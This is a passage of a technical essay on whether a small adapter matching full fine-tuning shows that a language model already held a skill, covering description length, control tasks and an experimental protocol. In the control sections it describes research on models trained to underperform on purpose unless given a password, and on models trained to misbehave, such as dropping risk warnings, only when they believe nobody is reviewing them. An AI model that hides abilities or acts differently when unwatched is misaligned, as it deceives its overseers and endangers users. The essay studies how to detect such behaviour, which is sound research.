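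A match doesn't show that the knowledge was already there, because even a small adapter may be large enough to store it. For example, specifying a number that the experimenter picked between 1 and 1,024 takes 10 bits, and thirteen 16-bit parameters can hold 208 bits.

The best reply is that the model could already add and training only specified which number to add, but this narrows the conclusion. A match shows at most that the frozen weights supplied whatever part of the task was too large for the adapter. In this example, the frozen weights supplied ordinary arithmetic, and the new rule came from the training data.

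Many useful skills may also be easy to describe briefly to a model that has the basics. A written explanation of long multiplication might take 300 characters, or 2,400 bits at 8 bits per character. Even a rank-1 LoRA adapter can store far more than that, so ordinary LoRA adapters are rarely too small to hold a new skill of this kind. Matches with far fewer parameters, such as those in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, are stronger evidence that the knowledge was already there.

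### A table of arbitrary facts

The argument works best on facts that follow no pattern. Suppose a company gives each of its 10,000 products one of 1,024 codes at random. Each code takes 10 bits to specify, so the whole table takes 100,000 bits, and knowing some codes doesn't help anyone guess the others.

A 13-parameter adapter has at most 2²⁰⁸ possible settings, so with a given base model it can produce at most 2²⁰⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible tables. If such an adapter matched a fully fine-tuned model that had learned every code, the base model would almost certainly have seen the table in pretraining. The codes are random, so training could not have assembled them from simpler parts.

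The adapter's size still matters because a rank-1 LoRA adapter that can hold 6 million bits has room for 60 such tables. So a match with that adapter would not show that the base model already contained any of the codes.

Most knowledge that people want to test for lies between these extremes. Diagnosing a disease, for example, takes many separate facts as well as general rules, and nobody can say in advance how many bits they add up to.

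### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues propose a way to measure how many useful bits a training run adds. It uses log loss in bits, so an answer with probability p under the model takes −log₂ p bits to encode.

They describe it with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of the base model. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She encodes the first answer using the model's current predictions and sends it to Bob. Both train their copies on that example in the same way, and she encodes the next answer with the updated model. The total number of bits she sends is the code length of the training labels, which equals the sum of the losses on each example just before the model trains on it.

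Some of those bits describe details that even the trained model could not have predicted. To remove them, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the final model would need to encode the same number of new examples. The result is the *excess description length*, or EDL:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on question xᵢ with answer yᵢ, θᵢ₋₁ is the model after i − 1 examples, n is the number of examples, and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss on new examples.

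In this example, the training set has five questions with four possible answers each. A guessing model has a loss of 2 bits per answer. In all three runs below, the final test loss is 0.2 bits.

| Run | Loss on each example when first seen | Code length | 5 × test loss | EDL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One example is enough | 2.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Gradual learning | 2.0, 1.4, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
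| Gradual learning, low learning rate | 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |

The first two runs start and end with the same loss, but the second took in more than twice as much information from its examples. Measuring accuracy before and after training would not reveal this difference. In the third run, the model learns slowly on its first pass through the data and reaches the same test loss after further passes, so its EDL is higher only because of the learning rate. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL depends on the training procedure, so the difficulty of choosing comparable learning rates for adapters and full fine-tuning affects this measure too.

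Dividing EDL by the number of trained parameters gives a figure that can be compared with the adapter's capacity. This is better than guessing how much information a task requires, but EDL measures only what one run absorbed, and a more efficient run might have needed less. Donoway and colleagues also warn that EDL counts any improvement in prediction, whether it comes from understanding, memorised patterns or a shortcut, so it does not measure knowledge.

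### What the toy models imply

Donoway and colleagues use simple models of learning to show how EDL behaves. Several of them bear directly on the four-step argument.

**Random labels.** Suppose the labels on 1,000 four-option questions are random. Encoding them during the first pass takes about 2 bits per label, or 2,000 in all. The final model still needs at least 2 bits per label on new questions, so EDL is about zero. This remains true even if the model later memorises all 1,000 labels, which requires storing about 2,000 bits. An adapter can therefore store much more information than helps it on new questions, and it may run out of capacity on a task that requires very little of that useful information.

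An EDL near zero is also ambiguous. A model that could already do the task well before training has losses of, say, 0.2 from the first example to the last, so its EDL is zero too. Only the scores distinguish this case, in which the frozen weights supply all the knowledge, from one in which there is no knowledge for them to supply.

For example, suppose a learner considers eight rules equally likely, and each rule predicts a different answer to the first question. Encoding the correct answer takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, after which the learner knows the rule. EDL is 3 bits even if the learner then uses the rule to answer a million more questions. A large improvement in performance therefore does not imply that the adapter had to store much.

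A low bit count cannot show whether training selected a familiar way of answering or a rule that nobody has used before. If the base model could already carry out all eight rules, selecting one looks like elicitation, but the bit count is calculated the same way for a rule like "add 3 to every answer".

Contrary to another claim by Donoway and colleagues, a single yes-or-no label cannot, on average, provide many bits about which rule is correct. If four of the eight rules predict "yes" and four predict "no", either answer leaves four rules. If only one rule predicts "yes", a "yes" leaves a single rule, but the learner would have given that answer a probability of 1/8, so encoding it would take 3 bits. The code length of the labels therefore still limits, on average, how much the learner can get from them, unless the choice of questions also reveals something about the correct rule.

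**Many separate facts.** Another model, based on the problem of collecting a full set of coupons, closely resembles the table of product codes. With K facts worth Δ bits each, and n training examples drawn at random,

EDL ≈ Δ × [K(1 − e^(−n/K)) − n e^(−n/K)]

For 10,000 codes worth 10 bits each, EDL eventually levels off at the expected 100,000 bits. But after 1,000 examples it is only about 470 bits, although the model has seen about 950 different codes and needs roughly 9,500 bits to store them. EDL is low because the test covers the whole table, and the model still fails on most of it. At this point, EDL therefore greatly underestimates how full the adapter is.

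An adapter can recover most of the gain from full fine-tuning by learning only the answer format. Suppose the reference answers have the form "The answer is 12", and the base model's loss is 6 bits on the wording and 4 on the number. Full fine-tuning reduces these to 0 and 3.5, while an adapter reduces them to 0 and 4. Total loss falls from 10 bits to 3.5 with full fine-tuning and to 4 with the adapter, so the adapter recovers 92% of the total improvement but none of the improvement on the number.

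The adapter has enough room to store a stock phrase, so the match is no evidence that the frozen weights contain the mathematics. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer or teaching the model the format beforehand. They also expect EDL per example to fall steadily as the dataset grows when training elicits an existing skill, and to rise at first when training teaches a new one. Learning a format can make EDL per example fall early even when the skill is new, so the start of the curve can be misleading.

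### Having the knowledge or having its parts

Even if the adapter is too small to hold the skill, the frozen weights may contain only part of what the skill requires. Suppose a model can add and can multiply single digits, and lacks only the procedure for long multiplication. If a tiny adapter supplies that procedure, the model will multiply as well after adapter training as after full fine-tuning. But it could not multiply large numbers before training, so it is at least debatable whether the knowledge was already there.

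Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to label pictures for DINO, a stronger model that had learned from images without category labels. DINO then classified much better than AlexNet. They describe this as eliciting a latent capability that DINO had never observed in pretraining. DINO had presumably learned to represent similar objects in similar ways, but it could not have learned which categories the experimenters wanted until it was given AlexNet's labels.

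A defender can reply that any skill can be divided into parts, and that what matters is how little is missing. This is convincing for assessing the risks of releasing a model, because many people could supply a few hundred missing bits, whether or not the model already had the dangerous skill.

The distinction matters more to an auditor who wants to know whether a model has been hiding an ability, or to a developer who wants to know whether filtering the pretraining data removed a subject. If the model has only the ingredients, it has hidden nothing, and the filter may have worked as intended. An adapter can match full fine-tuning whether the model already had the knowledge or only the ingredients, so a match doesn't show which is true.

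### Why a failed match does not prove absence

If a small adapter does worse than full fine-tuning, the base model may still have had the knowledge. The adapter may have been trained with a poor learning rate or too large a batch, or put in the wrong part of the network. In supervised fine-tuning, it may also have used its capacity to learn the wording of the answers.

Full fine-tuning may also teach a model new material, besides eliciting what it already knows. Suppose a base model scores 40% because it misunderstands the questions, and would score 70% if it understood them. A small adapter brings it to 70%. Full fine-tuning does the same but also teaches new material, reaching 85%. The adapter has closed only two thirds of the gap between the base model and full fine-tuning, although it elicited everything the model knew.

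Capacity estimates can mislead here too. Donoway and colleagues report that adapters begin to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter when training elicits a skill, and at 1 bit or more when it teaches one. They consider the reason for these thresholds an open question. If the thresholds hold generally, a skill that takes 1,000 bits to elicit may need an adapter with 10,000 to 100,000 parameters, whereas the usual estimate of 2 bits per parameter suggests that 500 would be enough. An experimenter who tried 1,000 parameters and failed could wrongly conclude that the model lacked the skill.

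An experiment with linear probes shows how a small trained component can miss what a model has learned. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations while the model's weights stay frozen. On selected language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning on the same labels. When they first fine-tuned the model on a weak model's faulty labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, the probe's average rose to 78%.

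The ten-point gap shows that a linear probe could not read the full answer from the model's final activations, but the model could still have represented the answer in a form that such a probe cannot use. Fine-tuning on faulty labels closed 60% of the gap, which suggests that much of the information the probe missed was easy to make accessible. The faulty labels may also have taught the model something, so the result does not settle how much the model knew before fine-tuning.

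### Comparing adapters on weak labels

In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weak model's labels. A researcher can compare an adapter with full fine-tuning in this setting by training both on correct labels or both on the weak labels. The four-step argument fits only the comparison on correct labels, which tests whether the adapter can reach the strong ceiling. The comparison on weak labels tests which method makes better use of a faulty supervisor.

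Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model reaches a ceiling of 90% with full fine-tuning on correct labels. Trained on the weak model's labels instead, the strong model scores 72% with full fine-tuning and 78% with the adapter. Full fine-tuning recovers 12 points of the 30-point gap, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.4, and the adapter recovers 18, a PGR of 0.6. The adapter appears to elicit more of the strong model's prior knowledge.

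It may only be worse at copying. The table shows one way these scores could arise on 100 yes-or-no questions.

| Method | Correct where the weak model is right (of 60) | Correct where it is wrong (of 40) | Total correct | Agreement with the weak model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 58 | 14 | 72 | 84 |
| Adapter | 56 | 22 | 78 | 74 |

The adapter does slightly worse than full fine-tuning where the weak labels are right and much better where they are wrong. Both methods start from the same base model, so a difference in prior knowledge cannot explain the gap. Full fine-tuning has reproduced more of the weak model's errors.

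Other ways of limiting training can have a similar effect. Burns and colleagues gained about 15 percentage points of PGR on language tasks by stopping training at the best point. The same gain would raise full fine-tuning from 0.4 to 0.55 in this example. Using the weak labels to decide when to stop gave only about a third of that benefit. An adapter with too low a learning rate might also copy fewer errors because it has learned less overall, so a badly tuned adapter could score higher than full fine-tuning.

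Training the adapter on correct labels too would show whether it can reach the 90% ceiling. If it reaches only 80%, its result on weak labels can look better than it is, because against this lower ceiling it has recovered 18 of 20 points, a PGR of 0.9. The PGR for both methods should therefore use the same ceiling.

This problem can arise in published work. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) used LoRA to train models from the Llama and Mistral families. For one pair of models, the weak model beat the strong ceiling on two of the four tests, which makes the PGR meaningless on those tests. On GSM8K, at least three of the ceilings were 12.6% or lower. Recovering the whole gap to a ceiling of 12.6% is little evidence of how much mathematics the strong model knows.

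### Experiments with wrong labels

Few studies seem to compare adapters and full fine-tuning directly on labels from a real weak model. The closest evidence comes from experiments with artificial errors. Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*, changed some of the training labels and fine-tuned BERT, an old and small model. One task, BANKING77, was to sort bank customers' questions into 77 types. Symmetric errors replace a label with any other at random, while asymmetric errors follow a pattern, usually replacing one type with another particular type.

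| Wrong labels on BANKING77 | Full fine-tuning, best point | LoRA, best point | Full fine-tuning, last epochs | LoRA, last epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60%, symmetric | 78.2 | 81.9 | 58.5 | 77.5 |
| 20%, asymmetric | 87.3 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 83.1 |
| 40%, asymmetric | 66.9 | 64.5 | 54.6 | 61.8 |

With correct labels, the two methods were nearly equal, at 92.9% for full fine-tuning and 93.0% for LoRA. With 60% symmetric label errors, LoRA led by 19 points at the end of training, but by only 3.7 when each method was at its best. Most of LoRA's final lead came from getting worse more slowly once it started fitting the errors.

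A weak model's mistakes tend to follow patterns, so the asymmetric results are more relevant to weak-to-strong training. With asymmetric errors, LoRA was still ahead in the last epochs on both tasks tested, at all three error rates. But full fine-tuning reached a higher peak in five of the six cases. If the experimenter can stop training at the right time, the adapter's advantage may disappear or reverse.

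Kim and colleagues also looked at training loss on a film-review task with 60% symmetric label errors. The adapters memorised fewer of the wrong labels than full fine-tuning did, but they also learned the correctly labelled examples much less well than they had when all the labels were correct. Bad labels can therefore make a small adapter fail on a task it could otherwise have learned, which is another reason not to infer from a failed match that the model lacked the knowledge.

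### Why an adapter might copy fewer errors

One explanation for why a small adapter might not copy the errors in weak labels is that it lacks the capacity to fit them. Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, proves that a rank-r adapter on a matrix with d rows and k columns cannot fit every possible set of labels once there are more than r(d + k − r) examples. At rank 16 on a 4096 by 4096 matrix, that is 130,816 examples, and most models have adapters on many matrices. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out copying the errors in a typical run with 10,000 weak labels.

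Steele's experiments are consistent with the theory on a smaller scale. Adapters of rank 2 and 4 on DistilBERT, a reduced version of BERT, could not fit all the labels when many were wrong, while ranks 32 and 64 came close even with 40% wrong. The learning rate was 0.00002, which is low for LoRA, so slow learning may account for part of the low-rank result. Steele leaves a complete comparison with full fine-tuning to future work.

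Capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because Burns and colleagues found that larger strong models reproduced fewer of the weak model's errors than smaller ones, despite having more room to store them. The larger models also had more knowledge that conflicted with those errors. A smaller adapter and a larger base model may therefore both reduce copying, but for different reasons.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, build a theory on the idea that fine-tuning takes place in few dimensions. They treat it as a regression in which the weak model uses d_w features and the strong model d_s, with an overlap of d_o. The weak model learns from n noisy labels and then labels N new examples for the strong model. The strong model's error due to the original noise is proportional to

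d_o/n + (d_s/N) × (d_w − d_o)/n

while the weak model's is proportional to d_w/n. The strong model inherits the weak model's errors in the features they share. In the others, those errors look like random noise and largely average out.

Suppose the weak model uses 100 features and learns from 1,000 labels, which gives an error of 0.1, and then labels 2,000 examples for the strong model. If the strong model uses 20 features and shares 10 of them with the weak model, its error is about 0.011. If it uses 200 and shares 80, its error is 0.082. If a small adapter restricts the strong model to fewer features, this would explain why it copies fewer errors. That is an extrapolation, because the theory assumes fine-tuning is low-dimensional from the start and does not distinguish adapters from full fine-tuning. The theory also assumes that the strong model's pretrained features can represent the task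 almost perfectly, which is much of what the four-step argument is meant to prove.

Aghajanyan and colleagues found that those of their RoBERTa checkpoints that needed fewer dimensions for fine-tuning also had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. However, the checkpoints differed in how long they had been pretrained, which could have caused both effects.

A strong model can also outperform its supervisor without knowing more. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for ridge regression, a method that penalises large weights to limit overfitting. If the teacher's penalty is too weak, a student with a suitable penalty can correct some of the teacher's errors and do better on new data. Restricting training to an adapter may act like such a penalty. In a different setting, they show that a student can learn easy features from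 its teacher and use its own pretraining for harder ones. This second case is closer to elicitation.

The knowledge can also come from both models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes that a strong model with 60% accuracy can learn from a weak model with 70% and reach 75% because the two know different things. Dong and colleagues cite its finding that the strong model gained more when the two models were less alike. On this account, part of the improvement comes from knowledge the strong model learned from the weak model's labels. An adapter trained on those labels could match full fine-tuning even though the strong model's frozen weights supplied only the rest of the improvement.

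## Comparison protocols that make adapter sufficiency informative

When a rank-16 adapter matches full fine-tuning, an adapter a thousandth of the size might have matched too. The rank-16 adapter might also have matched on a skill the base model lacked, in which case the match is no evidence of prior knowledge. Experimenters can test both possibilities by training adapters of many sizes and repeating the experiment on control tasks, where they know in advance whether the base model has the ability.

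### Performance against the number of trained parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a whole curve instead of a single match, from up to half of the gap with 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights to 95% with thousands or tens of thousands. A logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S, fits the relationship. On a logarithmic scale of trained parameters N, such a curve has the form

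share of the gap recovered = 1 / (1 + (m/N)^k)

where m is the number of parameters that recovers half the gap and k sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, if a model recovers half the gap with 100 parameters and 95% with 10,000, then k is about 0.64, and the curve predicts 81% with 1,000.

The value of m can distinguish tasks that look the same in a single comparison. A rank-1 LoRA adapter with 3 million parameters might match full fine-tuning on two tasks, with m equal to 100 on the first and 100,000 on the second. At 16 bits per parameter, half of the improvement on the first task fits in 200 bytes. On the second it may take up to 200 kilobytes, the size of a 35,000-word text, which leaves much more room for new material.

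The paper describes its figures as upper bounds on the smallest number of parameters needed. A badly chosen learning rate can make this number look too high. An adapter with ten weights will hardly change the model's output if it is trained at a learning rate suited to a billion, so each adapter size needs its own learning-rate sweep. A weak full fine-tuning baseline can make the number look too low. Suppose the base model scores 40 and a tiny adapter scores 58. The adapter has recovered 45% of the gap if full fine-tuning scores 80, but 90% if poor tuning leaves full fine-tuning at 60.

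The logistic pattern held across model families and sizes, subject areas and task formats, so a quirk of one answer format is unlikely to have produced it. It also held when the models could use more computation at test time. But learning the answer format could still explain the start of the curve on each task, because 10 to 100 parameters are enough to store a preference for short answers.

The number of trained parameters is a reasonable horizontal axis. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) found that training a random selection of weights was competitive with LoRA at a similar number of trained parameters, and concluded that the number matters more than the adapter's structure. But the Thinking Machines experiments showed that the adapter's placement also matters, so each curve should use the same kind of adapter in the same places throughout.

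### Changing what the model knew beforehand

A small m is still ambiguous, because a rule that is new to the model can also be short. A more direct test of any proposed measure of prior knowledge is to change that knowledge and check whether the measure changes too.

*Bits That Count* measures excess description length (EDL), the number of useful bits a training run adds. On tasks ranging from arithmetic and reading comprehension to science questions and multi-step reasoning, elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. The controlled experiments vary the model's prior knowledge, so they don't rely on classing a task as elicitation because it took few bits, which would be circular.

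Donoway and colleagues preview these experiments in their theoretical paper. Teaching a model multiplication in one notation beforehand reduced the information it needed later, as described earlier. It also changed the trend in EDL per example as the dataset grew, from the rise typical of teaching to the steady decline typical of elicitation. They report the two patterns in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a 1-billion-weight model called TinyStories-1B.

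This is the best evidence so far that EDL responds to prior knowledge. Whether the result carries over to knowledge from ordinary pretraining is less certain, because the researchers deliberately taught the multiplication skill shortly before testing for it, and it may have been unusually easy to access.

*Bits That Count* also uses EDL to predict when LoRA will fall behind full fine-tuning. Suppose a run adds 600,000 useful bits to a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters, or 0.2 bits per parameter. This is above the threshold given earlier for elicitation (0.01 to 0.1 bits) but below the one for teaching (1 bit or more), so the experimenter must know which kind of training the run is before making a prediction. How EDL per example changes as the dataset grows can help determine this without using the adapter's score, so the prediction need not be circular.

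### Abilities known to be present

A *positive control* is a task on which the base model certainly has an ability but doesn't normally show it. If a small adapter cannot bring out that ability, its failure on the target task is no evidence that the model lacks the skill that task requires.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced a way to build such controls. They fine-tuned language models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The tasks included programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. An experimenter can measure the hidden ability with the password, then omit the password and measure how much of that ability a training method restores. According to Kane and colleagues, the study found that a little fine-tuning was enough to reveal the locked abilities.

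When comparing adapters with full fine-tuning, researchers can use the password to measure what the model could do before the fine-tuning under study. Ordinary tasks offer no such measurement. Suppose a locked model scores 30 without the password and 80 with it. Fine-tuning without the password raises the score to 79 with an adapter and to 88 when all the weights are trained. The adapter achieves only 84% of full fine-tuning's gain, but it recovers 98% of the hidden ability. The last 8 points from full fine-tuning exceed what the model showed with the password, so they may well come from teaching.

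Some locks are harder to open. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared ordinary password-locked models with a new kind based on circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal activations on chosen inputs. They tried to recover the hidden abilities in three ways:

- Prompting recovered them in both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions.
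- Activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, failed on those questions.
- Fine-tuning was the only method that worked for the circuit-broken model on a programming task.

Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible. Their result also shows why experimenters should not conclude from prompts alone that a model lacks a skill. Almost any adapter may pass a positive control that uses an ordinary password lock, so a circuit-broken model is a harder test of whether an adapter is large enough and well enough trained.

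### Content known to be absent

A *negative control* is a task that requires something the base model cannot have learned. If a small adapter matches full fine-tuning on this task too, its match on the target task could also come from what the adapter learned in training rather than from the base model's prior knowledge. Experimenters can use invented facts, new rules or shuffled labels, each of which checks for a different problem.

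**Invented facts** can measure how much an adapter stores. A randomly generated table, like the product codes described earlier, contains a known number of bits. Training the adapter on this table, with the same placement and number of steps as in the main comparison, gives its practical capacity, which may be far from the usual estimate of 2 bits per parameter.

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained small networks to memorise 262,144 random entries of 9 bits each. A network with every weight trainable memorised 80.5% of the entries, or 2.9 bits per trained parameter. When they froze the interior at its random starting values and trained only the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output, the network memorised 4.5%, or 0.4 bits per trained parameter.

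Training on invented rules tests whether an adapter can learn a new procedure. The rules should range from a single sentence to a page of instructions, because even a tiny adapter will probably learn one as short as "add 3 to every answer." The experimenter then finds the longest rule on which the adapter still matches full fine-tuning. If that rule takes a page to explain, a match on the target task is compatible with the adapter having learned a page of new instructions.

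**Shuffled labels** separate the content of the answers from their format. The experimenter keeps the training questions but randomly reassigns the answers among them. The model can still learn to write a single letter instead of a paragraph, but not which letter is right. An improvement on new questions therefore probably comes from format, or from a mistake such as test answers leaking into the training set. When Donoway and colleagues permuted the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero, which confirms that it measures more than the amount of training.

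*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. It defines a model's *reachability* as the highest expected performance the model can attain from its current state under fixed limits on training procedure, information and budget. The model receives random rewards, which cannot teach it which answers are right. It could still improve by learning to finish its answers or write them in the expected format. A lack of improvement is also weak evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, because random rewards give training little direction.

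### Changing the base model

Another control keeps the task the same and changes the base model. The most extreme version replaces the pretrained weights with random ones, so the frozen part contains nothing learned from data.

Zhong and Andreas found that training only the embeddings can match training all the weights, even then. They compared the two methods on four tasks, using two-layer transformers of width 1024.

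| Task | Random interior, embeddings trained | All weights trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition of two numbers with a fixed modulus | 100% | 100% |
| Finding a marked item in a list | 100% | 100% |
| Addition of ten-digit numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 100% | 92.3% |

A match on tasks like these is therefore no evidence that pretraining taught the skill. Zhong and Andreas conclude that random transformers already contain some algorithmic abilities before any training, and that the right encoding of inputs and outputs makes them accessible. The result depended on width. At width 16, the random network solved only 26.6% of the ten-digit additions, compared with 67.5% for a network with all its weights trainable.

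*Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) compares a pretrained model with small networks trained from scratch. The pretrained model, bert-tiny, learned to classify film reviews when training was restricted to about 1,800 to 2,600 dimensions, or 0.43 to 0.62% of the number of parameters in the part being adapted. The networks trained from scratch needed 14 to 32%. This is consistent with the idea that pretraining reduces the adapter size required, but those networks also had different architectures. A cleaner test would compare pretrained bert-tiny with a randomly initialised bert-tiny. The paper warns against generalising to large language models from one small model and one task.

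For most language tasks, a randomly initialized base model is a weak control. A small adapter would fail on it because the model has no language ability, and that failure shows nothing about the particular knowledge in question. A more informative control is a base model that has language ability but probably lacks the skill, such as an early pretraining checkpoint or a model trained on data that leaves out the subject. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* makes this kind of comparison across model sizes, but smaller models also differ in width and may be harder to train on the same examples.

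Kane and colleagues used both control models and different adapter sizes. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the response. For example, one stopped warning users about obvious risks under those instructions. They also trained five matching controls that always behaved well. Ten kinds of prompting attack, with 100 responses to each, did not distinguish the misbehaving models from the controls.

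They then fine-tuned every model on 450 blatant examples of the relevant behaviour, without the special instructions. When they trained 5% of the parameters, each model with a hidden behaviour came to show it more strongly than its control. The difference was usually largest when they trained 3 to 10% of the parameters, but for the tendency to leave tasks unfinished, it was largest at 10 to 50%.

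These comparisons use the behaviour scores themselves. In their tests on openly released models, Kane and colleagues instead divide the score after limited training by the score after training the whole adapter. This ratio does not subtract the base model's score, unlike the share of the gap recovered. If a behaviour scores 20 before training, 22 after limited training and 80 after training the whole adapter, the ratio is 0.28 but the share of the gap is only 0.03. The difference is smaller for behaviours that are rare before fine-tuning, as many of these were. The experiments also test behaviours that every model can produce and some produce more readily, so they give only indirect evidence about knowledge.

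### Are artificially hidden abilities too easy to find?

One objection to positive controls is that a short fine-tuning run hid the abilities they test, so another short run may only have to undo that change. Other abilities might be hidden because pretraining never connected them with the kind of question the experimenter asks, and bringing those out could take a larger adapter. An adapter might then pass the positive control and still fail on a target skill that the model has.

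Researchers build artificial cases because few natural ones are well understood. Two setups, though still artificial, each address part of the objection. Circuit-broken models are harder to unlock, and a model pre-taught a skill in another notation has not been trained to conceal it.

Kane and colleagues provide some evidence from behaviours that nobody deliberately trained into the model. The open model Gemma3-27b-it tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, while Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct do not. When trained on distressed answers, Gemma needed only 15 to 25% of the LoRA parameters to express as much distress as it did with all of them. For the other two models, training up to 25% was not enough to match their own results with all the parameters. Gemma also learned distress from fewer parameters than it needed to answer in Greek or to fill its answers with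 references to birds.

The exact fraction can vary for the same model. In the comparison with Greek and birds, 5% rather than 15 to 25% was enough for Gemma to express distress about as strongly as with full training. The contrast with the controls is therefore more useful than any fixed threshold. Kane and colleagues did not estimate the method's rates of false positives or false negatives, and three natural models and a few behaviours are too few to show how often it would be wrong.

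If artificial hidden abilities are easier to bring out than natural ones, a failure on the target task is weaker evidence that the skill is absent. This objection does not weaken the evidence from a match, because interpreting a match depends mainly on the negative control.

### A protocol

An experimenter who wants a match to be evidence about prior knowledge could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the margin.** Choose the measure of performance, the equivalence margin and the number of seeds before the runs. Score the base model with a few examples of the answer format in its prompt, and state the margin as a share of the improvement expected from full fine-tuning.
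2. **Sweep both methods.** Give full fine-tuning and each adapter size their own range of learning rates, with the same number of attempts and with the best rate inside the range. Choose on validation questions.
3. **Control the training budget.** Compare the methods after the same number of examples, and repeat the comparison with at least one larger or smaller training set.
4. **Report size in several ways.** Give the rank, the model's width, the adapter's placement and the number of trained parameters. Compare the adapter's estimated capacity in bits with the information in the training answers.
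5. **Score held-out forms.** Test on rewordings, on other versions of the task and, where possible, on facts that the training set could not have supplied.
6. **Run both controls.** Match them to the target task in format, length and number of examples, and tune the learning rate for them too. Add shuffled labels if format might explain the gain.
7. **Trace the curve.** Train adapters of several sizes, roughly a factor of ten apart, on the target task and on both controls.

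The controls need the same care as the target task. If an experimenter tunes the adapter on the target task but gives the negative control, the invented facts, only a single run at a default learning rate, the adapter may fail to learn those facts for reasons unrelated to its capacity.

### An example with invented numbers

A researcher wants to know whether a base model of width 4096 already encodes which symptoms plant diseases cause. She writes 20,000 yes-or-no questions, trains on half of them, and tests on the other half, which covers facts absent from training. For the positive control, she locks the model's knowledge of animal diseases behind a password, and the model scores 82% when given the password. For the negative control, she invents 10,000 facts about imaginary diseases and decides each answer by a coin toss. All numbers in this example are made up.

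| Test, accuracy in % | No training | 100 parameters | 1,000 | 10,000 | All weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plant diseases, training questions reworded | 56 | 70 | 79 | 83 | 84 |
| Plant diseases, facts absent from training | 56 | 69 | 77 | 79 | 80 |
| Locked knowledge, without the password | 52 | 71 | 80 | 81 | 82 |
| Invented facts, training questions reworded | 50 | 50 | 52 | 61 | 95 |

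She has set a margin of 2 points, one twelfth of the 24 points that full fine-tuning gains on the absent facts. The adapter with 10,000 trained parameters trails full fine-tuning by one point on both plant tests. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point over 13 seeds per method, the 90% interval for full fine-tuning's lead runs from about 0.3 to 1.7 points. That interval is inside the margin, so the adapter matches full fine-tuning with 10,000 parameters, but not with 1,000.

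The matching adapter is tiny. It has 10,000 parameters, while a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single matrix of this width has 8,192. At 2 bits per parameter, it could still store 20,000 bits, enough for all 10,000 training answers. In the negative control, it stored far fewer. Its accuracy there was 61%, the score expected from memorising 22% of the answers and guessing the rest, which is about 0.22 bits per parameter. Memorising the same share of the plant answers would raise the score on the reworded questions from 56% to only about 66%, well short of the adapter's 83%.

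Memorised answers cannot explain any of the gain on the absent facts. But real diseases follow patterns, and the adapter might have learned from the training questions that fungi tend to cause spots. To check this, the researcher invents another set of diseases that follow similar patterns and tests full fine-tuning on facts absent from training. It scores 60%, when guessing would give 50%, so patterns of this kind could account for about 10 of the 24 points. Shuffling the plant answers raises the score by another 2 points, which suggests a small contribution from the answer format. The remaining 12 or so points, half of the gain, most likely come from facts the model learned in pretraining.

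Without the extra controls, she might have credited the whole improvement to prior knowledge. The estimate of one half is still rough, because the invented patterns may be easier or harder to learn than the real ones.

### What each combination of results supports

In the table, a match on the positive control means the adapter scores within the margin of the score with the password. On the target and the negative control, a match means the adapter scores within the margin of full fine-tuning, which must have clearly improved on the base model. All three results are for the same adapter size.

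| Target task | Positive control | Negative control | What the result supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match | Match | No match | The frozen weights probably supplied knowledge, or parts of it, that the adapter could not have learned. |
| Match | Match | Match | Nothing about prior knowledge, because the adapter had room to learn new material. A smaller adapter may be informative. |
| Match | No match | No match | Prior knowledge is still likely, but the failure to unlock a known ability needs an explanation, such as an unusually hard lock. |
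| Match | No match | Match | Nothing about prior knowledge. The adapter can learn new material more easily than it can open this lock. |
| No match | Match | No match | Some evidence that full fine-tuning taught something. The skill may also be harder to bring out than the locked one. |
| No match | Match | Match | The target may require more new information than the negative control, or be harder to optimise. |
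| No match | No match | No match | Nothing about the target. The adapter may be too small or badly trained. |
| No match | No match | Match | Nothing about the target, because this adapter also misses an ability that is known to be present. |

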